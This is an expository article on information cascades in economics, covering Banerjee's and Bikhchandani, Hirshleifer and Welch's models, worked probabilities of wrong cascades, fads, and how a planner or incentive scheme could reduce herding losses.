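# Does rational social learning lead to good collective outcomes? Information cascades and what they cost later decision-makers

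## The question and the basic model

In economics, social learning means revising one's beliefs by watching what other people do, seeing how their choices turn out, or talking to them. People choose restaurants, schools, medical treatments and shares this way, usually with good reason, since others often know something they don't. Economists began to study social learning closely in the early 1990s. They wanted to know whether a group chooses correctly when all its members learn from one another and reason correctly.

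Suppose a visitor is choosing between two restaurants, one crowded and one almost empty. A friend has recommended the empty one, but the many diners in the crowded one presumably had recommendations of their own, so the visitor reasonably joins them. Some of those diners, however, may also have followed the crowd despite a recommendation for the other restaurant, and the visitor can't tell which ones.

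Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) gives an example in which a hundred people choose, one after another, between restaurants A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51 percent chance of being the better one and B a 49 percent chance. Each person also has one private hint, and all the hints are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the hints favour B, but the person whose hint favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers the first one's hint from that choice. It cancels out their own hint for B, so they rely on the 51 percent and also go to A. Because the second person would have chosen A with either hint, the third learns nothing from that choice and faces the same problem as the second. All one hundred eat at A, although their hints taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

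Nobody in this example reasoned badly. The example is extreme, since the only person with a hint for A happens to come first. Calculating how often milder versions occur requires a model.

### Where the question comes from

Hayek (1945) described the underlying problem before the theory of information cascades existed. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* argued that the knowledge an economy needs exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" held by separate individuals, and that the task is to get it used. Hayek's answer was the price system. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people all over the world use less of it without having to know whether a mine closed or somebody found a new use for the metal.

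Many choices have no such price. A restaurant may charge the same whether it is full or empty, and a doctor considering a new treatment sees little more than which colleagues have adopted it. Three papers published in 1992, including Banerjee's, examined what happens when people have to rely on the visible choices of others. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, independently arrived at much the same mechanism while trying to explain why people in one place behave alike and why their common behaviour can change abruptly. Welch (1992), in *Sequential Sales, Learning, and Cascades*, applied it to companies selling shares to the public for the first time. When investors decide one after another, the later ones can do best by ignoring their own information and copying the earlier ones, so an offering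 tends to succeed or fail quickly.

### The simple binary model

Most of the later literature starts from a simplified version of the 1992 set-up, which Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues call the simple binary model in their 2021 survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*. An unknown state, either H or L, determines which action is correct, and the two states are equally likely at the start. People act once each, in a fixed order that everyone knows, and choose either to adopt something (a drug, a crop, a restaurant) or to reject it. Adopting is correct in state H and rejecting in state L. A correct action has a payoff of 1 and a wrong one has a payoff of 0.

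Before acting, each person sees a private signal, a piece of imperfect evidence about the state that nobody else sees. It is either h, which favours H, or ℓ, which favours L. The signal accuracy p is the probability that a signal points to the true state:

$$P(h \mid H) = P(\ell \mid L) = p > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Once the state is fixed, signals are independent, so one person's misleading signal does not make the next person's any more likely to mislead.

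People in this model are rational in the narrow sense that they update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, and take the action more likely to be correct. They know that everyone before them did the same. Each person cares only about their own payoff, which does not depend on how many others choose the same action.

A person who finds the two actions equally good tosses a fair coin in the 1992 paper and follows the private signal in the 2021 survey. The choice of tie-breaking rule changes the exact probabilities but not the general pattern.

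### Opposite signals cancel

In this model Bayes' rule comes down to counting. Suppose that p = 2/3, and picture 18 separate occasions on which two people each receive a signal. The state is H on nine of them and L on the other nine. On average the signals then fall out like this:

| | Both signals h | One of each | Both signals ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| State is H | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| State is L | 1 | 4 | 4 |

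Someone who knows of two h signals is in the first column, where the state is H 80 percent of the time, so the probability of H is 80 percent. Someone who knows of one h and one ℓ is in the middle column, where the two states are equally common, so the probability of H is 50 percent, the same as before any signal arrived.

The same thing holds for any number of signals. Each h multiplies the odds of H against L by p/(1−p), and each ℓ divides them by the same amount, so if d is the number of h signals minus the number of ℓ signals,

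$$\frac{P(H)}{P(L)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{d}.$$

With p = 2/3, each extra h doubles the odds of H. A lead of one gives H a probability of 2/3, a lead of two gives 4/5 and a lead of three gives 8/9. The probability depends only on the lead, so 52 signals for H and 50 for L give the same probability as two for H and none for L. A single ℓ cancels a lead of one but cannot reverse a lead of two.

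### Seeing signals and seeing only actions

How well the group does depends on what the people further down the line can see.

Suppose that each person sees every earlier signal. By the law of large numbers, the share of signals that point to the true state approaches p, so after n people correct signals outnumber misleading ones by about (2p−1)n. With p = 2/3, a hundred signals typically include 33 more correct than misleading ones, which gives odds of more than eight billion to one in favor of the true state. Weak signals only slow this down. Even if p is 0.51, the majority of ten thousand signals points to the true state about 98% of the time.

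Early people do make mistakes in this regime. With p = 2/3 the first person is wrong a third of the time and the fifth person about 21 percent of the time. But the errors die out so fast that their sum over an endless line of people is finite. On average it comes to

$$\frac{2p(1-p)}{(2p-1)^2},$$

which is exactly four people when p = 2/3 and about fifty when p = 0.55. The finite total does not depend on the binary set-up. As Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026), in *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, point out, public signals would keep the expected number of mistakes finite for any kind of signal that carries some information, and the chance of a mistake would shrink exponentially along the line. This regime is the natural benchmark, since it shows what the group could achieve with the information its members already hold.

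Suppose that people see all earlier actions but none of the signals behind them. What they have learned from others can be summarized by the social belief, which is the probability that an outside observer who sees only past actions gives to a state. The first person has only a private signal, so the first action reveals that signal, and after an adoption the social belief in H is p. As more people act, the social belief need not keep improving as it does when signals are public, even at a slower rate.

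In the simple binary model, rational social learning does not lead to good collective outcomes. After a few people have acted, the record of actions outweighs any single signal, so each person's best action no longer depends on their private signal. Economists call this an information cascade. An action taken in a cascade reveals nothing about the person's signal, so the social belief stays the same and the next person faces the same decision. The first few signals therefore determine all later actions, even though they may have been misleading.

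A herd, which is slightly different from a cascade, is a run of identical actions that never ends. In the simple binary model, a cascade always produces a herd because nothing arrives to break it. With richer signals, a herd can occur without a cascade. Each person in the line would have acted differently after a strong enough signal, but nobody receives one. Early papers used the two terms loosely, and what Banerjee called herd behaviour is close to what Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch called a cascade.

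Bikhchandani and colleagues observed in 1992 that, for any given sequence of signals, until a cascade begins people behave the same whether they see their predecessors' signals or only their actions. After that, behaviour in the two cases can differ. If signals are public, a long enough run of contrary signals eventually changes everybody's behaviour, but people who see only actions never learn that those signals exist.

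The problem arises from an information externality, meaning that people have no reason to take into account how their choices affect what later people can learn. Banerjee's second diner loses nothing by going to A. If that diner had followed the hint for B instead, the third, who also had a hint for B, would have seen one choice for each restaurant and gone to B, as would everyone after. The second diner would not have shared in the later diners' gain.

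In many settings people can simply tell each other their signals, and then the benchmark is within reach. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) chose to study the case where only actions are visible, partly because it is the least informative and partly because what people do may be more believable than what they say. In some problems, though, actions reveal as much as signals would. Banerjee gives the example of people who each receive a noisy measurement of some quantity and announce their best estimate of it. Each estimate can take any value, so later people can work out the measurement behind it, and the estimates converge on the truth. The loss arises when the available actions are too coarse to convey the information behind them, as with a choice between two restaurants.

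### What counts as a good outcome

Asking whether the group "chooses correctly" leaves open how to score it, and economists have used several scores which do not always agree.

The oldest criterion for a good collective outcome is how often people far down the line are right. Asymptotic learning occurs when the social belief converges to the truth as the number of people grows. In the standard model, this is equivalent to everyone from some point on taking the correct action. Asymptotic learning occurs when signals are public, but not in the simple binary model with visible actions.

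A stricter test counts the mistakes people make along the way. In *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning*, Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2023) use W for the number of people who take the wrong action. Asymptotic learning means that W is certain to be finite. Efficient learning, a test that Rosenberg and Vieille introduced in 2019, means that the average of W is finite as well. The first condition can hold without the second. If the chance of more than n mistakes were 1/n, for example, the number of mistakes would always be finite, but its average would be infinite because very large numbers of mistakes would not be rare enough. When people are choosing between medical treatments, each mistake is a patient given the wrong one, so it matters a good deal whether the crowd finds the right treatment after ten people or ten million.

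Both of those scores treat the line as endless and everyone in it as equally important. Smith, Sørensen and Tian (2021), in *Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation, and Contrarianism*, instead add up everyone's expected payoffs, giving each person a fraction δ of the weight of the person before. They then ask what an imagined planner would do who wants the highest total and knows only the public record of actions. People who follow their own signals to help those who come later are wrong more often themselves, and the planner has to weigh that against the later gain. The closer δ is to 1, the longer the planner holds off a cascade, but even a planner with δ very close to 1 eventually lets one start.

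Banerjee uses a simpler welfare test, based on which rules people would prefer before they know their place in the queue. In a large population almost everyone will be a late decider, so the test comes close to measuring how late deciders fare. It implies that people might all agree to stop the first few from seeing one another's choices.

### Other reasons for doing what others do

People who behave alike have not necessarily learned anything from one another. Easley and Kleinberg (2012), in *Network Effects*, distinguish two motives for imitation. People may copy others because their behaviour carries information about what they know, or because copying benefits the copier directly, as with a technology that becomes more useful as more people own it. The simple binary model includes only the informational motive. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch listed further sources of conformity,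 including the punishment of deviants and a preference for being like others, and Banerjee added managers who copy one another to look competent to their employers.

People who drive on the right because everyone else does are not wasting information, and there is no hidden truth for them to find. Conformity based on sanctions or shared benefits also gets harder to shift as more people join in, whereas a cascade still rests on the evidence of its first few members, so a modest piece of public news can overturn it however long it has lasted.

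In everyday settings, learning from others and liking their company are usually mixed as motives and hard to tell apart. Fishman, Fishman and Gneezy (2019) studied students on a university campus who regularly chose between two adjacent food stands that looked much the same from outside. When many of the students were new, they tended to pick the stand with more people at it. When most had already tried both, this tendency disappeared. A liking for company should not fade as students get to know the food, so the new students seem to have been learning from other people's choices.

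## How a cascade starts and how often it is wrong

In the simple binary model, two people are enough to start a cascade, and the probability that they lead everyone else to the wrong choice can be calculated. The calculations here use the 1992 rule for ties, under which an indifferent person tosses a fair coin, and most assume a signal accuracy of 0.7.

### The first four people

Person 1 has only a private signal, so they adopt after an h, reject after an ℓ, and are right 70 percent of the time.

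Person 2 can work out person 1's signal from person 1's action. Suppose person 1 adopted. If person 2 also has an h, there are two signals for H and person 2 adopts. If person 2 has an ℓ, the two signals cancel and person 2 tosses a coin. A rejection by person 2 therefore shows that they have an ℓ, but an adoption could come from an h or from an ℓ and a coin toss.

Person 3 has to allow for that coin when the first two have both adopted. In state H, two adoptions happen if both signals are h, or if the first is h, the second is ℓ and the coin comes down for adopting. The probability is p² + p(1−p)/2, or 59.5 percent at p = 0.7. In state L it is (1−p)² + p(1−p)/2, or 19.5 percent. Two adoptions therefore make H about three times as likely as L. If person 3 has an ℓ, that divides the odds by 7/3 and leaves them at about 1.3 to 1, still in favour of H. So person 3 adopts whatever the signal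 and is in a cascade. The result holds for any signal accuracy, because the odds that remain after the ℓ are

$$\frac{1+p}{2-p},$$

which is more than 1 whenever p is above 1/2.

If the first two people chose differently, they must have had opposite signals. Person 3 then knows no more than person 1 did and follows the private signal.

After three adoptions, person 4 realises that person 3 would have adopted with either signal. The third adoption therefore gives person 4 no new information, so person 4 faces the same choice as person 3 and also adopts whatever their own signal, as does everyone after. A cascade starts when the number of adoptions and the number of rejections differ by two. Two rejections in a row do not start one if they follow a single adoption, because the first rejection only cancels the adoption. Person 4 is then in the same position as person 2 after one rejection.

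A lead of two always arrives sooner or later. Two people starting from a balanced record choose differently with probability p(1−p), which is 21 percent at p = 0.7 and never more than 25 percent. If they do, the record is balanced again and the next two have a fresh chance to agree. The probability that no cascade has started after an even number n of people is therefore

$$\left[p(1-p)\right]^{n/2}.$$

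The chance that no cascade has started after ten people is about 0.04 percent when signal accuracy p is 0.7, and below 0.1 percent for any signal accuracy. Weak signals hardly delay a cascade. On average, 2.5 people act before one starts when p = 0.7, and about 2.7 when the signals are almost worthless.

Bikhchandani and colleagues proved in 1992 that a cascade is certain to start when signals have a finite number of possible values, apart from some special cases. This is because if people kept using their own signals, those who came later would eventually be almost certain of the right choice from earlier actions. No single signal could then change their minds, so they would stop using their signals.

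### The probability of a correct cascade

Suppose the state is H, so that adopting is correct. Of every 1,000 pairs who start from a balanced record at p = 0.7, about 595 both adopt, 195 both reject and 210 split. A split delays the cascade but does not affect which way it will go, since the next pair starts from the same position with the same probabilities. The chance that the cascade is correct is therefore the share of adopting pairs among those that agree:

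$$P(\text{correct cascade}) = \frac{p(p+1)/2}{1-p(1-p)} = \frac{p(p+1)}{2(1-p+p^2)}.$$

At p = 0.7, the probability that a cascade is correct is 595/790, or 75.3 percent. Roughly one cascade in four is therefore wrong, even though everyone in it has reasoned correctly.

Watching others makes people more accurate, but the gains nearly stop after the sixth person. The first two people are each right 70 percent of the time, the third and fourth 74.2 percent, and the fifth and sixth 75.1 percent. No later person is right more than 75.3 percent of the time. If the signals were public, the fifth person would be right 84 percent of the time and the twenty-fifth 98 percent, and the hundredth would have a negligible chance of being wrong.

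A convenient way to express the loss is to ask how much of the possible improvement people get. Someone deciding alone is right with probability p, and someone late in the line could be right with near certainty if signals were public, so the possible gain is 1−p. The share of it that a cascade delivers works out to

$$\frac{p(2p-1)}{2(1-p+p^2)}.$$

| Right when deciding alone (p) | Right in a cascade | Share of the possible gain |
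|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51.3% | 0.7% |
| 60% | 63.2% | 7.9% |
| 70% | 75.3% | 17.7% |
| 80% | 85.7% | 28.6% |
| 90% | 94.0% | 39.6% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 49.0% |

The share of a lone decider's errors that a cascade avoids rises with signal accuracy but never reaches one half, as Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their survey. The reason is clearest when signals are nearly perfect. Almost every wrong cascade then starts with a misleading signal to the first person and a correct one to the second, who follows the first on a coin flip. The flip goes that way half the time, so in this case a cascade is wrong about half as often as a person deciding alone.

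With weak signals the gain all but disappears. At p = 0.51 a person in a cascade is right 51.3 percent of the time, which is hardly better than guessing, although enough public signals of the same quality would all but settle the question. Weak signals are where pooling would do the most good, since nobody can get far alone. But a lead of two arrives about as quickly with weak signals as with strong ones, and two weak signals are not worth much. (If indifferent people followed their own signals, cascades would be right somewhat more often, but the gain from weak signals would still be tiny.)

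### The order of the signals

Because the first lead of two determines every later choice, the outcome depends on the order of the signals as well as on what they are. Someone who saw four signals, two h and two ℓ, would consider the two states equally likely. The table gives the probability of each outcome after four people have acted, for every order in which these signals can arrive.

| Order of signals | Adoption cascade | Rejection cascade | No cascade yet |
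|---|---|---|---|
| h h ℓ ℓ | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| h ℓ h ℓ | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| h ℓ ℓ h | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| ℓ h h ℓ | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| ℓ h ℓ h | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| ℓ ℓ h h | 0% | 100% | 0% |

In the top row the third and fourth people both hold an ℓ and adopt, while in the bottom row they both hold an h and reject. The probabilities in the rows between come from the coin tosses. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that the final outcome depends on chance events in the sequence that have no bearing on which action is better. The earliest of these matters most. At p = 0.7 there is an 89.5 percent chance that everyone ends up doing what person 1 did.

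If similar groups face the same choice separately, path dependence implies that some of them will settle on opposite answers only because of who went first. Bikhchandani and colleagues thought that tonsillectomy might be an example. In England in 1938, surgeons in some regions removed children's tonsils at half the national rate and in others at three times that rate, and the only explanation investigators could find was a difference in "medical opinion". The pattern fits, but it would look much the same if doctors in each region had trained under the same teachers, so the case illustrates path dependence more than it tests it.

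### Why a small disclosure can end a long cascade

In an adoption cascade at p = 0.7, the social belief in H is 75.3 percent. This is also the probability that the cascade is correct, because the social belief is what an outside observer would infer from seeing the cascade. One h signal alone would justify a belief of 70 percent, and two would justify 84.5 percent. The evidence behind the cascade is therefore stronger than one signal but weaker than two, however many people have joined it.

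Now suppose a health authority publishes a study against the treatment everyone is adopting, and the study provides exactly as much evidence as one private signal. The odds in favour of H fall from about 3 to 1 to about 1.3 to 1. The next patient with an ℓ will now reject the treatment, so the cascade is over.

Even weaker evidence can break the cascade. A contrary disclosure is enough if its probability of being right is above (1+p)/3, which is only 56.7 percent at p = 0.7. This threshold does not depend on how many people have already adopted. If everyone had instead seen all the earlier signals, a million signals would typically favor the true state by about 400,000, and one more study would change nothing.

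A disclosure that breaks a cascade does not always reverse it. After the disclosure, the next person follows their own signal. If it is an h, that person adopts and the old cascade resumes. If the next two people both have an ℓ, a rejection cascade begins. An ℓ followed by an h puts everybody back where they were just after the disclosure. At p = 0.7, a contrary disclosure of this strength leads people to the right action 62 percent of the time if the old cascade was wrong, and to the wrong action 11 percent of the time if it was right.

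The fragility of cascades is partly a good thing, because a wrong cascade is easier to undo when it rests on little information. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how often the thousandth person in line is in a correct cascade if public signals, each as accurate as a private one, occasionally appear. At p = 0.75, the figure is 81 percent with no public signals, 86 percent with an average of one per thousand people, and 98 percent with an average of ten.

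The rise and fall of a hybrid corn in one New Mexico village may have been a cascade that broke. Among 84 growers, the share planting it rose from zero in 1945 to 60 percent in 1947, because it yielded three times as much as the old seed. Two years later the share fell to 3 percent, when the villagers decided that the corn tasted worse. But they had eaten the corn themselves, so they could have given it up because of its taste without any cascade having existed.

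Even without public announcements, a cascade can break if a few people ignore everybody else and act on their own signals. *How fragile are information cascades?* (Peres, Rácz and colleagues, 2018) studies a line of decision-makers in which nobody can tell who these independent people are. They dissent only when their signals contradict the cascade. Since correct signals are more common than misleading ones, dissent is more frequent when the cascade is wrong, so later people can eventually tell whether it is wrong by counting dissenters.

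The share of people who act independently should shrink along the line, but not too fast. If it does not shrink, independent people go on making mistakes of their own forever. If it shrinks so fast that only finitely many ever appear, a wrong cascade can survive the last of them. Peres and colleagues proved that the best share falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is a person's place in the line. The probability of a mistake then also falls in proportion to 1/t. At p = 0.7, their formulas imply that roughly the first 24 people should all act independently. By the thousandth person, the share is only about 2.4 percent, and the chance of a mistake is about 0.7 percent.

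### Fads

A cascade can also break without new evidence if people suspect that circumstances have changed. Bikhchandani and colleagues used this to explain fads, which they described as "seemingly whimsical swings in mass behavior without obvious external stimulus".

In their example, the signal accuracy is 0.9 and the state stays fixed for the first hundred people. Just before person 101 acts, the state has a 10 percent chance of being redrawn, with H and L equally likely. Half of redraws give the old state, so the chance that the correct action has changed is 5 percent.

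Suppose the first hundred people are in an adoption cascade. At this accuracy, the cascade is right with probability 94 percent. Allowing for the possible redraw, the social belief in H falls to 89.6 percent, just below the 90 percent accuracy of a single signal. If person 101 has an ℓ, H now has a probability of 48.8 percent, so person 101 rejects. Person 102 is in much the same position, and if both have an ℓ, everyone after them rejects as well.

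Two ℓ signals in a row have a probability of 1 percent if the state is now H and 81 percent if it is now L. Weighting these by the beliefs gives

$$0.896 \times 0.01 + 0.104 \times 0.81 \approx 0.0935.$$

So behaviour reverses at least 9.35 percent of the time, although the correct action changes only 5 percent of the time. The true figure is about 10.3 percent, because an ℓ followed by an h gives the next two people another chance to start a reversal. If all signals were public, behaviour would reverse very close to 5 percent of the time.

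About half of the reversals happen because the original cascade was wrong and people discover this once they pay attention to their own signals again. Another two fifths follow a change in the state. Only about one in ten takes people away from the action that is currently correct.

The example also works only if signals are accurate. With a 5 percent chance that the state has changed, person 101 stays in the cascade unless p is above about 0.887. At p = 0.7, the chance of change has to exceed about 10.5 percent before the cascade breaks. Reversals are then even more frequent relative to the chance of change, with an 11 percent chance leading to a reversal about 27 percent of the time.

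Allowing the state to change only once is rather artificial, since restaurants and web browsers can get better or worse at any time. Moscarini, Ottaviani and Smith showed in 1998 that if the state can change before every decision, but does so rarely enough, cascades still form but always end. Old actions are evidence about an old state, so during a cascade the social belief drifts back towards 50 percent until somebody's own signal matters again. *Action Volatility in a Changing World* (Huang, 2022) uses the same set-up to prove that, in the long run, actions switch less often than private signals but more often than the state. With a signal accuracy of 0.8 and a 1 percent chance of change before each decision, the state changes once every 100 people on average, and no cascade lasts longer than 19 people. Signals switch about every third person, and the average time between changes of action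 is between 3 and 44 people.

This extends the 1992 result from a single episode to a permanent pattern. But Huang found that people who see all past signals sometimes switch even more often than people who see only actions. In simulations with a signal accuracy of 0.6 and a 1 percent chance of change, they switched about 50 percent more often, because a cascade keeps people steady while a stream of weak public signals does not. Frequent swings in behaviour therefore don't by themselves show that information has been lost.

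### A wrong herd with a continuous choice

The same problem can arise when people have more than the two actions considered so far. In Banerjee's main model, people choose any point on a line from 0 to 1, and exactly one point pays anything. Each person has a probability α of receiving a signal that names a point. The signal is right with probability β, and otherwise it names a point at random. People see earlier choices but not whether the choosers had signals.

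Someone who has no signal and nobody to copy picks 0, so the others can infer that this person knows nothing. Banerjee chooses the remaining tie-breaking rules to make herding as rare as possible.

Suppose the first person picks 0.62 and the second does too. The third has a signal for 0.35. The first person must have had a signal, and it was as likely to be right as the third person's own, so those two signals balance. The second person may have had no signal and simply copied. But the second person may also have had a signal for 0.62, which is practically impossible unless 0.62 is right, since two mistaken signals would never name the same point. That possibility tips the balance by a factor of

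$$1 + \frac{\alpha\beta}{1-\alpha},$$

so the third person gives up 0.35 and picks 0.62. Everyone after does the same, unless their own signal names a point that somebody has already chosen, which can happen only if that point is the right one.

If nobody chose the right point before the herd formed, nobody ever will. In a very large population the probability of this is

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)}{1-\alpha(1-\beta)}.$$

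When half of the people have signals and half of the signals are right, the chance that the herd never finds the right point is one third. In the other two thirds of cases, somebody chooses the right point early on, a later person's signal confirms it, and everybody picks it from then on. If the same people chose without watching each other, only a quarter of them would be right, but somebody would be certain to find the right point. If only a tenth of signals are right, the chance that the herd never finds it rises to 82 percent.

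A continuous range of options does not by itself give people a reason to vary their choice with their information. In the earlier example of noisy measurements, a slightly different signal leads to a slightly different estimate. Here, a near miss earns nothing, so the third person gains nothing by moving from 0.62 a little way towards 0.35. The only sensible choices are the points that somebody's signal has indicated, so many different signals lead to the same action, and the action does not reveal which one the person had. Banerjee suggests that people would reveal more if they could vary how much they invest in an option, but adds that this is often impossible because machines, for example, come in only a few sizes.

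## What joining a cascade costs the people who come later

Because of the information externality, a person who reveals a signal bears the whole loss from doing so, while other people get the whole benefit. The examples below calculate both the loss and the benefit for a signal accuracy of 0.7.

### An improvement that costs nothing

Under the 1992 rule, person 2 tosses a coin when their signal contradicts person 1's action. Person 3 may therefore see two adoptions and join a cascade even though the first two people received opposite signals.

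Now suppose person 2 follows the private signal instead. Person 2 is still right 70 percent of the time overall, but two adoptions now always mean two h signals. Late deciders are then right 80.6 percent of the time, up from 75.3 percent. If every later person who is indifferent does the same, the figure rises to

$$\frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2} = \frac{0.49}{0.58} \approx 84.5\%.$$

If person 2 follows their own signal instead of tossing a coin, nine more late deciders in every hundred choose correctly, and nobody is worse off. But person 2 has no reason to prefer the signal, because the benefit goes entirely to others. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if person 2 is slightly overconfident and follows the signal because they overrate it, the average decision from person 3 onwards improves.

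From here on, indifferent people follow their own signals. The first three people then do as well as they would if all signals were public. To reduce the externality that remains, someone would have to accept a worse expected outcome for themselves.

### A sacrifice that pays off after five people

After two adoptions, the social belief in H is 84.5 percent. Person 3 will be right 84.5 percent of the time if they adopt regardless of their signal, and 70 percent of the time if they follow it. Revealing the signal by following it therefore lowers person 3's accuracy by about 14.5 percentage points. The whole loss comes from the 36 percent of cases in which person 3 has an ℓ, when adopting is still right 70 percent of the time and rejecting only 30 percent.

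Suppose person 3 makes this sacrifice and everyone afterwards acts in their own interest. If person 3 has an h, the lead grows to three and the cascade that follows is right 92.7 percent of the time. If person 3 has an ℓ, the lead falls to one and people start using their signals again.

Person 4 gains nothing from this, because even if persons 3 and 4 both have an ℓ, the four signals only balance, and person 4 would do equally well by adopting. Persons 5 and 6 gain 3.04 points each, and persons 7 and 8 gain 4.32 points each. The total of 14.7 points is slightly more than person 3 gave up, so the group comes out ahead with only five successors. With a hundred successors, they make about five more correct decisions, while person 3 loses about one seventh of a correct decision.

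Person 3 still has no reason to do it. No single successor would compensate person 3 in full, because none gains more than 5.2 points, and most of those who would gain have not yet arrived.

### How long a group should hold off

A group could agree that everybody follows their own signal until the lead reaches three. A cascade would then be right with probability

$$\frac{0.7^3}{0.7^3+0.3^3} \approx 92.7\%.$$

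It could also wait for a larger lead. The table shows the average number of wrong decisions that lines of 100 and 1,000 people would make under each rule.

| Lead that starts a cascade | Cascade is right | People who act before it starts | Mistakes in a line of 100 | Mistakes in a line of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (selfish behaviour) | 84.5% | 3.4 | 16.0 | 155.7 |
| 3 | 92.7% | 6.4 | 8.8 | 74.4 |
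| 4 | 96.7% | 9.3 | 5.8 | 35.1 |
| 5 | 98.6% | 12.1 | 4.9 | 17.7 |
| 6 | 99.4% | 14.8 | 5.0 | 10.5 |
| 8 | 99.9% | 20.0 | 6.1 | 7.1 |

For 100 people, the best lead to wait for is five, which cuts the number of mistakes by more than two thirds. Waiting for a larger lead makes things worse, because people who follow their own signals are wrong 30 percent of the time and too few people come later to make up for those mistakes. For 1,000 people, the best lead is eight. If all signals were public, the average number of mistakes would be about 2.6 however long the line was, which is fewer than even the best rule based on visible actions can achieve.

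A group that never allowed copying would make 30 mistakes in every 100 decisions, almost twice as many as a selfish group. Copying is useful, but a selfish group starts copying too soon.

### The planner's optimum

Smith and colleagues solved this problem for general signals and for any number of actions. Their planner maximises

$$E\left[(1-\delta)\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\delta^{\,n-1}u_n\right],$$

where $u_n$ is the payoff of the nth person and δ is the weight of each person relative to the one before. Since private signals stay hidden, the planner can only give each person a rule, which says what action to take for each signal they might have.

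A rule affects the next person's payoff and also how much later people learn from the action. If π is the social belief in H, the highest value the planner can reach satisfies

$$v(\pi)=\max_{\text{rules}}\ \sum_a P(a)\,\big[(1-\delta)\,u(a)+\delta\, v(\pi_a)\big].$$

Here P(a) is the probability that the person takes action a under the rule, u(a) is the expected payoff when they do, and π_a is the social belief afterwards. Setting δ to zero removes the second term and leaves ordinary selfish herding.

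The equation also describes one long-lived person who experiments alone. *Informational Herding and Optimal Experimentation* (Smith and Sørensen, 2006), an earlier version of the same work, made this its main point. A gambler with two slot machines who cares about future winnings will try both for a while but eventually settle on one. If it is the worse one, this is the same kind of failure as a wrong herd, except that a herd spreads it over many people.

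In the simple binary model, the planner has each person follow their private signal until the planner lets a cascade start, so the only choice is how large a lead to wait for. At p = 0.7, the planner does what selfish people do unless δ is above about 0.81. The planner waits for a lead of three when δ = 0.9, six when δ = 0.99, and eight when δ = 0.999. The value of δ above which the planner departs from selfish behaviour is about 0.78 when signals are almost uninformative and 0.91 when they are 90 percent accurate.

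Smith and colleagues proved that as δ rises, the range of social beliefs at which the planner allows a cascade shrinks. A cascade is worth only the payoff from repeating one action, while experimenting is worth more when the future counts for more. A planner who is indifferent between the two at one value of δ therefore strictly prefers to experiment at a higher one.

If signals are bounded, however, the range never disappears. When the social belief in H is close to 1, even the strongest contrary signal barely moves it. A person who acts on that signal is almost certainly making a mistake that loses nearly the full difference in value between a right and a wrong action. The benefit to later people approaches zero as the belief approaches 1, so past some point the loss exceeds the benefit for any δ below 1.

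A planner who doesn't experiment for ever must accept some risk of a wrong herd. At p = 0.7, a planner with δ = 0.9 accepts a 7.3 percent chance of a wrong cascade, compared with 15.5 percent under selfish behaviour. By that planner's standard, only about half of the selfish group's risk is a failure, so a society stuck on the wrong choice has not necessarily learned badly. The planner's chance of a wrong herd falls towards zero as δ approaches 1.

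### Favouring the less popular action

When signals are richer, the planner can also decide how much evidence a person needs for each action. Selfish people with symmetric payoffs choose whichever action is more likely to be right. The planner requires less evidence for an unpopular action than for a popular one, because later people learn more from it. If almost everyone would adopt anyway, later people learn little from an adoption, but they can infer from a rejection that someone had strong evidence against adopting.

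Smith and colleagues illustrate this with a professor and a student who each write one paper. Economics is in either a "high-brow" or a "low-brow" state, and a paper's payoff is 1 if it matches the state and −1 if it does not. Each of them has a private signal about the state, and the student also sees which kind of paper the professor wrote. A signal in favour of the high-brow state can at most double its odds.

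A professor who cares only about their own paper always writes a low-brow one if the prior probability of the high-brow state is below one third, so the student learns nothing from it. A professor who cares only about the student's paper writes a high-brow paper after a strong enough signal if the prior probability is above one fifth.

Suppose the prior probability of the high-brow state is 30 percent. The selfish professor writes a low-brow paper and the student copies it, so both are right 70 percent of the time. The altruistic professor writes a high-brow paper whenever their own evidence makes the high-brow state at least 37 percent likely. The professor is then right only 64 percent of the time, and the student 71.5 percent. The professor's 6-point loss outweighs the student's 1.5-point gain, but a longer line of students would reverse that.

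The altruistic professor's cutoff rises with the prior probability, from one third when the prior is 20 percent to 42 percent when it is 50 percent and 47 percent when it is 80 percent. As high-brow theory becomes more popular, the professor needs more evidence before writing a high-brow paper. Smith and colleagues call this contrarian behaviour and prove that it is optimal for any δ if the signals meet a regularity condition, which many standard continuous distributions satisfy.

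The condition ensures that if two observers see the same action, the one who was more optimistic beforehand is also more optimistic afterwards. It fails with binary signals. The more optimistic observer may realise that the person would have adopted with either signal, and so learn nothing from an adoption that would have made a more doubtful observer more optimistic. The planner in the simple binary model therefore does not adjust the cutoff gradually, and only tells some people who would have joined a cascade to follow their own signals.

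A planner who cares a lot about the future may go further and use actions as a code. If one action is slightly worse than another in both states, nobody would choose it on their own, but the planner may still tell people with certain signals to take it because it gives later people one more message to read. Smith and colleagues also give an example with δ = 0.95 in which, at some social beliefs, the planner tells people with strong evidence for H to take the action that suits L, and vice versa. With two actions, this reversal cannot happen if δ is below one half.

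### Rewarding people whose successors copy them

If people cared about the planner's total as much as the planner does, they would follow the optimal rules without being paid, but selfish people need a reward. In Smith and colleagues' model, each person receives the amount by which their action improves the prospects of the people after them.

That amount depends on the true state, which nobody knows. But the next person has a fresh signal, so their action is evidence about the state, and the planner can base the payment on both people's actions. With two actions taken in the usual order, a person earns more if their successor copies them, as long as neither the current belief nor the belief after their action is in the cascade range.

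Rewarding people for being copied works, even though too much copying is the problem, because people with different signals have different expectations about their successors' signals. Someone with an ℓ thinks the next person is fairly likely to have one too, while someone with an h does not. A prize for being copied after a rejection is therefore worth more to the person who has evidence for rejecting.

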